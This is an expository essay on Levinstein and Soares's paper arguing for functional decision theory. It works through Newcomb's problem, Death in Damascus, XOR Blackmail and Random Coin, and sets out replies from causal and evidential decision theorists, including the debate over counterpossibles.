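# Cheating Death in Damascus: Levinstein and Soares's Case for Functional Decision Theory

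## Death in Damascus and why causal decision theory gives unstable advice

Decision theory is the study of what you should choose, given what you believe and want. Philosophers have mostly worked with two answers. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act you expect to cause the best outcome. The two theories agree about most choices, because acts are usually good evidence of what they cause. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

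"Cheating Death in Damascus", by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, argues that both theories fail and offers a third, functional decision theory (FDT), which says to choose the act that would be the best output of your decision algorithm, taking into account everything that depends on that output. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. The preprint first appeared in March 2017 with a MIRI blog post, *New paper*. That May, Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented the paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle, with an abstract that described "fatal counterexamples" to both older theories. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the final text in May 2020 (volume 117, issue 5). The abstract of that version (Levinstein and Soares 2020) still mentions the counterexamples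 but no longer calls them "fatal".

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Both theories need two things from an agent. Her credences are her degrees of confidence in propositions, expressed as probabilities. Her utilities are numbers for how good or bad she finds each outcome. The expected utility of an act is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, with the more probable outcomes weighing more. What EDT and CDT disagree about is which probabilities should do the weighing:

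EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. P(s | a) is the agent's credence in s on the supposition that she in fact does a, so every correlation between act and state counts. In the 2019 manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the CDT formula uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, in which do(a) stands for an intervention on a causal graph that sets the act to a and changes only what is downstream of it. A state that isn't downstream of the act keeps the probability it had. Causal theorists have also formulated CDT in other ways, including with subjunctive conditionals and with hypotheses about what depends on what, but the differences don't matter for the cases here.

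The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

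If dollars measure utility, the expected utility of one-boxing under EDT is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing. Under CDT, your choice does not affect the contents of the opaque box, so your credence that it contains the million is the same number, q, for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 whatever the value of q.

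This is an argument from dominance. An act is dominated if some alternative does better in every possible state of the world, and two-boxing does better than one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty. But dominance reasoning is reliable only when the act doesn't affect which state the world is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. His reasoning fails because studying affects whether he passes. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists argue, taking one box has no such effect on what is in the opaque box.

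One-boxers answer that they end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality, and that this is no reason to be irrational. Levinstein and Soares think one-boxing is right, but they concede that intuitions about the case are too divided for it to settle anything. So they look for problems on which people agree more, starting with a story about Death.

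### The appointment book

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the story to decision theory in 1978 in "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility", one of the founding papers of CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees by camel to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

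Brad Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces versions of the tale back to the ninth century; Gibbard and Harper's is a variant of the one in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*. A web page titled *Death in Damascus* reports that the passage is missing from the freely available draft of Gibbard and Harper (1976), *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a working paper of January 1976.

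Gibbard and Harper added Death's appointment book to the story. It lists a time and a city for each person, and a person dies if and only if they are in the listed city at the listed time. Someone wrote the entries weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this, so he takes being in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow as strong evidence that the book lists that city.

Suppose he leans toward staying. Then he should think the book probably lists Damascus, and since nothing he does now can alter the entry, CDT favours Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he should think the book probably lists Aleppo, and CDT favours Damascus. This is decision instability, in which becoming confident that you will do one act makes another look better. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this feature, because two-boxing stays exactly $1,000 ahead even as you become surer that you will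 take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

Gibbard and Harper defended CDT. They distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants, and held that efficacy should guide choice. So defenders of CDT first noticed the puzzle that a choice can be rational by their theory's standard and stop being rational once the agent has made it.

### Deliberating to 0.5005

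Levinstein and Soares make the problem asymmetric by charging $1 for the camel to Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is free, and you value your life at $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor who made his prediction yesterday and cannot change it.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee | 999 | −1 |

A causal theorist can try to handle unstable choices by requiring a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best supposing you have decided on it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable here. If you have decided to stay, Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth 0 and fleeing would be worth 999. If you have decided to flee, fleeing is worth −1 and staying would be worth 1,000.

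Causal theorists turned to Brian Skyrms's model of how deliberation unfolds over time, set out in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). In this model, the agent has credences about what she will do. Since Death never errs, her credence that he is in Damascus must equal her credence that she will stay; call it p. Her act doesn't affect where Death is, so she uses the same p to assess both options. Staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − p), because if she stays, she survives only if Death is in Aleppo. Fleeing is worth 1,000 × p − 1.

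Suppose she starts with p = 0.9. Staying then has a causal expected utility of 100 and fleeing 899, so CDT initially favours fleeing. Since she believes she maximises causal expected utility, she should become more confident that she will flee. But that is evidence that Death went to Aleppo, so the credences she used to calculate these values are out of date, and she has to recalculate them.

How far she moves at each step depends on the updating rule. Skyrms requires her to "seek the good", which means raising her credence in exactly those acts that look better than the status quo, the current expected utility of the whole problem (179.9 when p is 0.9). Suppose she first lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6. Fleeing still has the higher expected utility, 599 against 400, so she lowers p again, perhaps to 0.4. She has now overshot, because staying has an expected utility of 600 and fleeing only 399,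 so she starts to raise p again.

| Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 999 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 599 |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| 0.4 | 600 | 399 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1 |

Her credences stop changing only when the two values are equal, because then she has no reason to become more confident that she will choose either option. Setting 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1 gives p = 0.5005, which fixes her equilibrium credences. Without the dollar fare, p would be exactly 0.5.

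She has to adjust gradually to reach the equilibrium. If she became certain of an act whenever it looked better, her probability for it would alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Armendt notes that adjustment in continuous time converges on the equilibrium without oscillating. Adjustment in discrete steps can oscillate, but it converges if the steps shrink suitably.

### What to do at the balance point

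An equilibrium credence is a belief about what you will do. It doesn't settle what you should do, and causal theorists disagree about that.

James Joyce, a philosopher at Michigan, argued in 2012 that you must not act on an assessment of your options while you can still get relevant evidence for free. Your own calculations are evidence about where Death is. If you act on the figures 100 and 899, you ignore some of that evidence, like a blackjack player who takes another card without looking at the one lying face down in front of her. You have used all of the evidence only when you reach equilibrium, where the options tie and you may choose either.

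In 2008, Frank Arntzenius treated equilibrium as a requirement on the agent's beliefs. On his view, an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, and describing deliberation step by step is only a way to help us see that an equilibrium exists. Levinstein and Soares read him as holding that CDT determines only what you should believe about your choice, not which acts are rational. They find that unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action.

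For generality, Levinstein and Soares also let the agent toss a mental coin of any bias. The coin is only pseudo-random, so Death can foresee how it will land, though she can't. They say she will want a coin that matches her equilibrium credences, landing on "stay" with probability 0.5005, because any other bias would shift her credences and make one of the cities look better. They write in a note that a coin with a 0.6 chance of "stay" would make staying more attractive. This looks like a slip, since the table's payoffs then give an expected utility of 400 for staying and 599 for fleeing.

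Armendt thinks these refinements are unnecessary because instability was never a defect. His "unadorned" CDT ranks your options at each moment by your beliefs at that moment, so the ranking changes only when your evidence does. A good adviser likewise revises his advice when he gets relevant information, but not without reason. Armendt also doesn't think you must always deliberate to equilibrium. Because deliberation takes time, it can be rational to stop early and do whatever currently looks best. Once you can see where the deliberation is heading, his practical advice is to "just pick". He thinks Joyce and Arntzenius could accept that advice too, and working out an exact equilibrium is hard in any problem more complicated than this one.

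This is a good answer to the charge that CDT contradicts itself, because no single set of beliefs yields two incompatible rankings. It is less helpful to someone deciding what to do, since whichever act she settles on will then look like the wrong one. Armendt accepts that no pure act in the problem is immune to foreseeable regret, but he doesn't count the regret against the choice.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* raises a difficulty for those who rely on the balance point. Skyrms's model scores a state of indecision as a weighted average of the options under consideration. But suppose Death can foresee how your indecision will resolve. Then staying undecided means certain death, while each city, considered on its own, seems to offer an even chance of survival. Both cities look better than staying undecided, so the indecision isn't stable, and neither city is ratifiable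 either. In a sharper version of the case, Death predicts perfectly how indecision will resolve but predicts direct choices correctly only 60% of the time. Surely you should then pick a city and take your 40% chance, though whichever you choose, you will wish you had chosen the other. Schwarz lists several things a causal theorist could say (that you face a dilemma in which everything is forbidden, that the theory gives no advice, that the answer is indeterminate, or that some backup rule takes over) but isn't sure which is right.

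The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow replied in the comments that a fixed-point theorem guarantees equilibrium probabilities however one lists the options. If indecision is an option, the equilibrium gives it probability zero and each city one half. But giving each city one half is hard to distinguish from being undecided, so the theory would seem both to require indecision and to forbid it. Gallow advises leaving indecision off the list of options. Schwarz agreed, but insisted that any theory that recommends indecision as a solution must account for cases where indecision is punished. The case that worries him is close to Levinstein and Soares's own set-up, in which Death foresees the mental coin toss.

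A causal theorist might try to avoid these problems by adopting a theory whose advice doesn't shift. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow says he would like such a theory, because he thinks a permission that lapses as soon as you use it is no permission at all. He calls a theory stable if it ranks all the options using only the payoffs and the probability of each state given each act, so that your credences about what you will do make no difference. EDT is stable in this sense. But Gallow proves that a stable theory must give up a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. The principle says that if your choice doesn't affect whether some event E happens, and two acts are equally rational if E is false, then you can compare them by considering only which is more rational if E is true.

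The proof uses two modest assumptions: you shouldn't choose an option whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every other option, and if you are neutral about risk, you should treat an expected sum like a known one. In the example, there is a prize behind one of two doors, A or B. Usually a perfect predictor has put it behind the door you won't choose, but with some small probability it is behind A whatever you do. A is better in that exceptional case. In the usual case the doors are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is therefore better overall.

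But under the principle, adding a state in which both doors have the same payoff also can't change their ranking. By adding or removing such states, Gallow can scale and shift the payoffs you expect on the supposition that you choose A. He adjusts them until the slightly uneven problem has the same expected payoffs as the symmetrical one, where the doors tie. A would then have to be both better than B and equally good, so no stable theory can satisfy the principle.

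Ordinary CDT satisfies the Sure Thing Principle but is unstable. Arntzenius's theory, which counts as stable, violates the principle. Gallow notes that Skyrms's and Joyce's theories violate it too, though they don't quite count as stable, because in some problems the credences you start with affect where you end up. This is uncomfortable for causal theorists, because they argued for taking both boxes by reasoning separately about each way the world might be, where your choice can't affect which way it is.

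### A dollar to die in Aleppo

Levinstein and Soares have a simpler objection, which is that CDT counts fleeing as worth the $1 fare even though the agent is certain she will die wherever she goes. At equilibrium, her credence is 0.5005 that Death is in Damascus and 0.4995 that he is in Aleppo. According to CDT, fleeing therefore improves her chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point. She values her life at $1,000, so this improvement is worth exactly the fare, and the two options tie. But she also knows that Death is a perfect predictor, so her choice can only affect whether she dies a dollar poorer. If she lets the matching coin decide, she pays that dollar just under half the time.

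She can truly say, in the causal theorist's sense, that she would have lived if she had gone to the other city. Levinstein and Soares call this "cold comfort" and ask, "Why pay $1 when you do not have to?"

MIRI's announcement put the criticism more strongly, claiming that a CDT agent will give up "arbitrary amounts of utility" in a pointless flight. The amount does have a limit, because she would never pay more than her life is worth to her. Below that limit, whether the criticism holds depends on which causal theorist she follows. If the fare rises to $999, the equilibrium credence in staying rises to 0.9995, and both acts are worth 50 cents. An agent who randomizes with those probabilities flees only once in 2,000 times. But Joyce permits either act whatever the fare, so on his view she may still pay $999 to die in Aleppo.

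A causal theorist can fairly answer that nobody at equilibrium has to pay. Both acts are permissible there, and an agent following Armendt's advice to just pick may pick Damascus and keep her money. That defence doesn't cover an agent who has to act before she reaches equilibrium. If she is still 90% confident of staying, unadorned CDT values fleeing at 899 and staying at 100, so it requires her to buy the camel ride. EDT values staying at 0 and fleeing at −1 whatever she expects to do, so it has her stay, as does FDT.

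## Functional decision theory and its answers to Death in Damascus and XOR Blackmail

The agent stays in Damascus under both EDT and FDT. EDT's reason is that going to Aleppo would be evidence that Death is there, while FDT's is that Death's location depends on how she decides, even though nothing she does now can cause him to change his plans. This claim about dependence is central to FDT and is easiest to see with two copies of the same agent.

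### One algorithm in two places

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, you and your psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, a longer MIRI paper by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), you each get $1,000,000 if you both cooperate and $1,000 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. You know that you both reason in the same way. CDT recommends defecting, because your choice doesn't affect your twin's and defecting earns you an extra $1,000 whatever she does. She reasons likewise, so you both defect and get $1,000 each.

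Functional decision theorists think of you as running a decision algorithm, a procedure that takes your beliefs, utilities and observations and returns an act. Your twin runs the same procedure on the same inputs, so if it returned "defect" for you, it would return "defect" for her too. You are therefore choosing between a million each and a thousand each, and you should cooperate. EDT also recommends cooperating, but because your cooperation is evidence of hers.

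Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If you see one display 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, you can be confident that the other would too, although no signal passes between them. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say, the systems' behaviour subjunctively depends on that function, meaning that if its output were different, both systems would behave differently. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answers would write something else if the calculator displayed something else. Correlation alone is not enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

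A reliable predictor's forecast depends on what your algorithm returns, much as your twin's choice does, whether she simulates you or works from notes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* extends this to Death's appointment book, which lists Damascus because your algorithm returns "stay". This holds even if someone wrote the entry before you were born, since a function's output doesn't change with the date. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the dependence is weaker but still there.

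### Intervening on the algorithm

Where CDT intervenes on the act, FDT intervenes one step earlier. In the causal theorist's graph of Death in Damascus, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to Death's location, so setting the act leaves Death where he is. In the functional theorist's graph, the arrows start from a node for the output of her algorithm. Setting that node changes her act and Death's location together. Levinstein and Soares's slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The formula is:

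FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a)) × u(o[a, s])

The symbols a, s and u mean the same as in the formulas for EDT and CDT, P is still the agent's credence function, and o[a, s] is the outcome of doing a in s. G is her graph of what depends on what, both causally and logically. FDT(P,G) is the act that FDT's procedure outputs given those credences and that graph. The formula omits her utilities and observations, which are also inputs, because each problem fixes them. The operator do(FDT(P,G) = a) sets the output to a and recalculates everything that depends on it. The probability in the formula is therefore her credence that the state would be s if her deliberation ended in a.

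FDT appears in its own formula, which may look circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent only needs a variable standing for the result of her deliberation, and she can have one before she knows its value. The theory still ranks acts, rather than algorithms she could switch to.

In Death in Damascus, setting the output to "stay" puts Death in Damascus with probability 1, and setting it to "flee" puts him in Aleppo:

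U(stay) = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1,000 = 0

U(flee) = 0 × 999 + 1 × (−1) = −1

Neither line includes her credence that she will stay, so becoming more confident of one act can't make the other look better. The argument also doesn't require Death to predict perfectly. If he is right with probability r, staying is worth 1,000(1 − r) and fleeing is worth a dollar less.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the algorithm's output to "one-box" gives a 99% chance that the opaque box is full, and setting it to "two-box" gives a 1% chance. The expected utilities are therefore the same as under EDT, and FDT recommends one-boxing. FDT recommends this only if the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. If the predictor looked only at eye colour, an FDT agent would take both boxes, even if eye colour and choice were closely correlated.

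### A letter about termites

To show that FDT isn't just EDT with a different justification, Levinstein and Soares need a case where the two disagree. The traditional counterexample to EDT is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking itself is harmless in this case, so CDT and FDT recommend it, but EDT seems to recommend not smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion.

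Evidentialists have a good reply in the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion works by making you want to smoke, then the desire (the "tickle") is already evidence that you have the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. The correlation can matter only if you don't know what you want. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and add that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They advise philosophers to abandon the example.

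Levinstein and Soares instead use XOR Blackmail, from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The letter tells her that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

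- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay.

In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". In Yudkowsky's *termite dilemma*, the predictor adds that he didn't put the termites there, and Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail. Once the letter arrives, should she pay?

Under EDT, she should pay. Assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. Given that she has the letter, paying means that the house is sound, so the expected utility of paying is −1,000. Refusing means that the house has termites, so the expected utility of refusing is −1,000,000.

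Under CDT, she should refuse. Let q be her credence, once she has read the letter, that the house has termites. Paying has no effect on them, so q is the same for both acts:

U(pay) = −1,001,000q − 1,000(1 − q)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000q

Refusing is better by exactly $1,000, whatever q is.

FDT also recommends refusing. The output of her algorithm affects whether the predictor sends the letter, but it doesn't affect whether there are termites. Levinstein and Soares therefore get the same two sums, with her prior credence P(termites) in place of q, and the same difference of $1,000. Strictly, this overstates what a disposition to pay costs her, because it charges her for letters that never arrive:

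| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Someone who would pay gets the letter only when her house has no termites. Her disposition to pay therefore costs her $1,000 × P(no termites) on average, which is a loss unless she was certain from the start that the house was infested.

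Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 houses have termites, regardless of whether their owners are disposed to pay. If all the owners are disposed to pay, the predictor sends 990 letters and collects $990,000. If they are all disposed to refuse, he sends 10 letters and collects nothing.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay in XOR Blackmail, but they differ on what would have happened if the agent had paid. A CDT agent who refuses and has termites thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter, and an infallible predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent in the same position thinks that if she had paid, the predictor would not have sent the letter.

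### Where EDT goes wrong

Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. An evidentialist can cite this difference to defend paying, much as one-boxers argue in Newcomb's problem. But the comparison is misleading here, because a disposition to pay lowers the average loss among recipients only by causing people with sound houses to receive the letter.

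The tickle defence doesn't help, because the predictor forecasts the act itself. Even if the homeowner knows her own desires perfectly, whether she pays is still evidence about the termites. Yudkowsky and Soares say that requiring a ratifiable act doesn't help either. I'd be wary of that claim only if "ratifiable" has the same sense as in Death in Damascus. In that sense, if she has the letter and supposes she has decided to pay, she can infer that the house is sound, and refusing would then save her $1,000.

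 Whether that rules out paying depends on whether the predictor tracks her decision or the act that follows it.

Other evidentialists dispute the counterexamples or amend the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) says Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue convincingly that the medical cases would have to be highly unusual to cause trouble for EDT. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for when EDT's conditional credences mislead, and replaces the misleading ones with equal values. Termites are then equally likely whether or not the homeowner pays, so EDT recommends refusing. But the same repair makes the opaque box in Newcomb's problem equally likely to be full whether the agent takes one box or two. The repaired theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, giving up the one-boxing that attracts many people to EDT.

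David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", like an ostrich with its head in the sand. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs and Levinstein say they think Lewis was right about EDT but wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem. FDT also recommends one-boxing there, but for a reason other than its being good news. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a different case, called Torture.

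John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each one a light flashes red or green. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails, and with 10% probability if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

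If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he does pay, the red light is weaker evidence, because he may be in the second round looking at a light he rigged in the first. The sequence of lights must then be red-red or green-red. If the sequence is red-red, the second light carries no information, so the probability of torture is 0.9. If the sequence is green-red, the two lights cancel out, so the probability is 0.5. John can't tell which sequence he is in, so his credence lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

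This reasoning depends on a disputed view about how to learn from evidence when you don't know what time it is. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is then about 0.84 whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one light bright and the other dim, so that no two of his experiences are alike. John's credence in torture is then 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't. Paying costs him at most $2, so under EDT he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

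But the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. Paying only produces extra red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture. Under both CDT and FDT, John refuses, because neither his act nor his algorithm influences the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports the same charge, but they prefer Torture because it needs no extraordinary predictor, only John's knowledge that he will act consistently. In Torture, John also tampers directly with the signal. The tickle defence fails again, because the relevant factor is John's choice, not what he feels beforehand.

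They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reject the requirement because it sometimes forbids every option, as in Death in Damascus. Ahmed has denied that EDT is ostrich-like in the sense that matters to him, since it doesn't recommend taking a pill to make yourself believe that all is well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill, but paying for a less informative light still seems foolish. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case with a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He concludes only that for almost any two theories, you can find a case where one does better on average.

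### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

FDT avoids these errors only if the agent can work out what would happen if her algorithm returned something else, which is the main unfinished part of the theory. FDT(P,G) is a fixed function, so if it returns "stay" for certain inputs, it does so as a matter of mathematics. Supposing that it returns "flee" for those inputs is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Conditionals that start from an impossible supposition are called counterpossibles, and Levinstein and Soares admit that there is no full theory of them. They say FDT needs one, unless someone finds another way to formulate FDT.

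Levinstein and Soares admit a second gap. A predictor may run only a decent approximation of your algorithm, and her forecast should still vary with your choice. Accounting for this requires a measure of how similar two algorithms are, which they don't have. They reply that neither gap affects the cases in their paper, because on any acceptable theory copies of the same function would change together. This is reasonable for a perfect predictor like Death, but it leaves open how much an imperfect copy would change.

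Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Both theories need a graph. Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, so FDT's formula takes the graph as given. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible.

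Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks the problem is more serious. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars, so the theory could not rank any acts.

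His other worry is that the resulting credences may be incoherent. An agent who supposes that FDT returns a different output presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, some of which entails that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of inconsistent claims, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt one of Joyce's theorems, which derives expected utility maximisation from constraints on preference and belief, but the theorem assumes that credences remain coherent under a supposition.

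Schwarz also asks how much else to hold fixed when supposing that FDT returns a different act. Suppose FDT returns one act for this problem and another for a different problem. If changing the first output might also change the second, FDT could recommend an act here because of benefits in the other problem. He wonders why the agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. Such agents could exist, so that supposition isn't impossible.

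Kocurek (2024) develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. His reply relies on an ambiguity. "The winner could have been taller" can mean that the person who won could have been taller, or that someone taller could have won. Similarly, "my algorithm could have returned a different act" can be about the particular function you run, or about whatever algorithm you have. No function could have returned a different output, so the supposition is impossible on the first reading. On the second reading, it is contingent because you could have had a different algorithm, so FDT doesn't need counterpossibles.

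He argues that this reading also suits most people better, because they don't know which function describes their decision-making. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if she is certain which algorithm she runs and remains certain while supposing a different output. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. It might hold for someone after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or for a decision theorist wholly convinced by a theory. It is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and Soares and Fallenstein developed functional decision theory with such agents in mind.

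Kocurek says that the contingent reading is arguably enough for FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. That seems right for predictors, since someone who studied you would have made a different forecast if you had been a different sort of agent. The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is harder. Your choice and your twin's are linked because you both run the same function, which can't return two outputs for the same input. But on the contingent reading, if you had run a different algorithm, your twin might not have run it too. A shared origin might restore the link, but then the argument relies on a fact about the twins' history.

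For agents who do know their algorithm, Kocurek points to several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the usual method of considering the worlds most similar to ours. Others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. A third approach, which he has helped to develop, treats an impossible supposition as a change in the meaning of the words that state it. All of these allow some counterpossibles to be true and others false, so it doesn't follow that everything would be true if FDT returned a different act.

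The third approach also gives his answer about probability. When theorists state the laws of probability, they use "not" and "and" in the classical sense, but an agent may use those words differently in her own reasoning. An intuitionist, for example, doesn't accept every claim of the form "A or not-A", and may be less than certain of one. Her credences can still obey the laws as the theorist states them. Similarly, someone supposing a contradiction can be certain of "A and not-A" in her own sense of "not" while giving probability zero to "A and not-A" in the classical sense.

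On this account, you test a counterpossible by looking for interpretations that make its supposition true and checking whether they also make its conclusion true. But there are vastly many interpretations, and which are reasonable depends on the context. Kocurek accepts that this part of the problem remains, and suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which dependencies are worth tracking. He doesn't address how similar a predictor's model must be to your algorithm before her forecast depends on what you decide.

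## Random Coin, Death on Olympus, Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

Random Coin, from Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), requires only the assumption that Death's prediction varies with what the agent decides, not a full theory of counterpossibles. As before, Death has chosen a city and the agent survives if she is in the other one, but the trip to Aleppo is now free. A man called Rhinehart offers to sell her an indeterministic coin for $1, which lands heads half the time. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but can only guess how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he knows where she will be.

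Under EDT and FDT, going straight to either city is worth 0, because Death will be there. Letting the coin choose is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499, so she should buy it. Under CDT, let p be her credence that Death is in Damascus:

U(stay) = 1,000(1 − p)

U(flee) = 1,000p

U(buy) = 499

The first two values always add up to 1,000, so one of them is at least 500 and the coin is never the best option. This remains true however further deliberation changes p. Ahmed's own proof covers any fee above zero.

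Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse to buy the coin. But they acknowledge in a note that the case counts only against Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and that some other version might recommend buying it.

### What Death can foresee

Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* comes close to supplying such a version. An agent whose deliberation ends in a tie needs something to break it, and Schwarz asks whether Death can foresee the tie-break as well as the coin. With his payoffs converted to dollars, the average results are:

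| Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 500 | 499 |
| Only the coin | 500 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better than EDT in two of the four situations, but only if the evidentialist can't also break ties unpredictably. In any case, EDT does much better in Random Coin, where Death foresees everything except the coin.

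Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in that situation, because Death punishes it, as in his cases without equilibria. Buying the coin isn't stable either. If the agent becomes certain she will buy it, she should think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo is worth $500, a dollar more than buying the coin. But if a backup rule scores each unstable state by how good it looks to someone in it, buying the coin ranks highest.

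Schwarz isn't convinced that buying the coin is right, however. Suppose the agent has to give up her arms to get it. Under EDT and FDT, she should still make the trade if losing her arms is less than half as bad as dying. But once she expects to make it, a causal theorist will tell her that she has an even chance of surviving with her arms if she goes to Aleppo instead. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they see that both cities are bad choices and assume that some option must be rational. A functional decision theorist would deny that she has that even chance, since Death would be in Aleppo if she decided to go there.

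Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends refusing the coin outright. One objection to buying the coin is that an agent who can randomize in her head has no reason to pay for one. Levinstein and Soares block this by stipulating that Death can foresee any mental coin toss. Lu doubts that this makes sense, because even a perfect simulation of the agent's reasoning would stop at the tie between her options. That seems wrong if the simulation includes whatever breaks the tie in her brain, since a process that looks random to her can still be predictable to someone with a complete copy of it.

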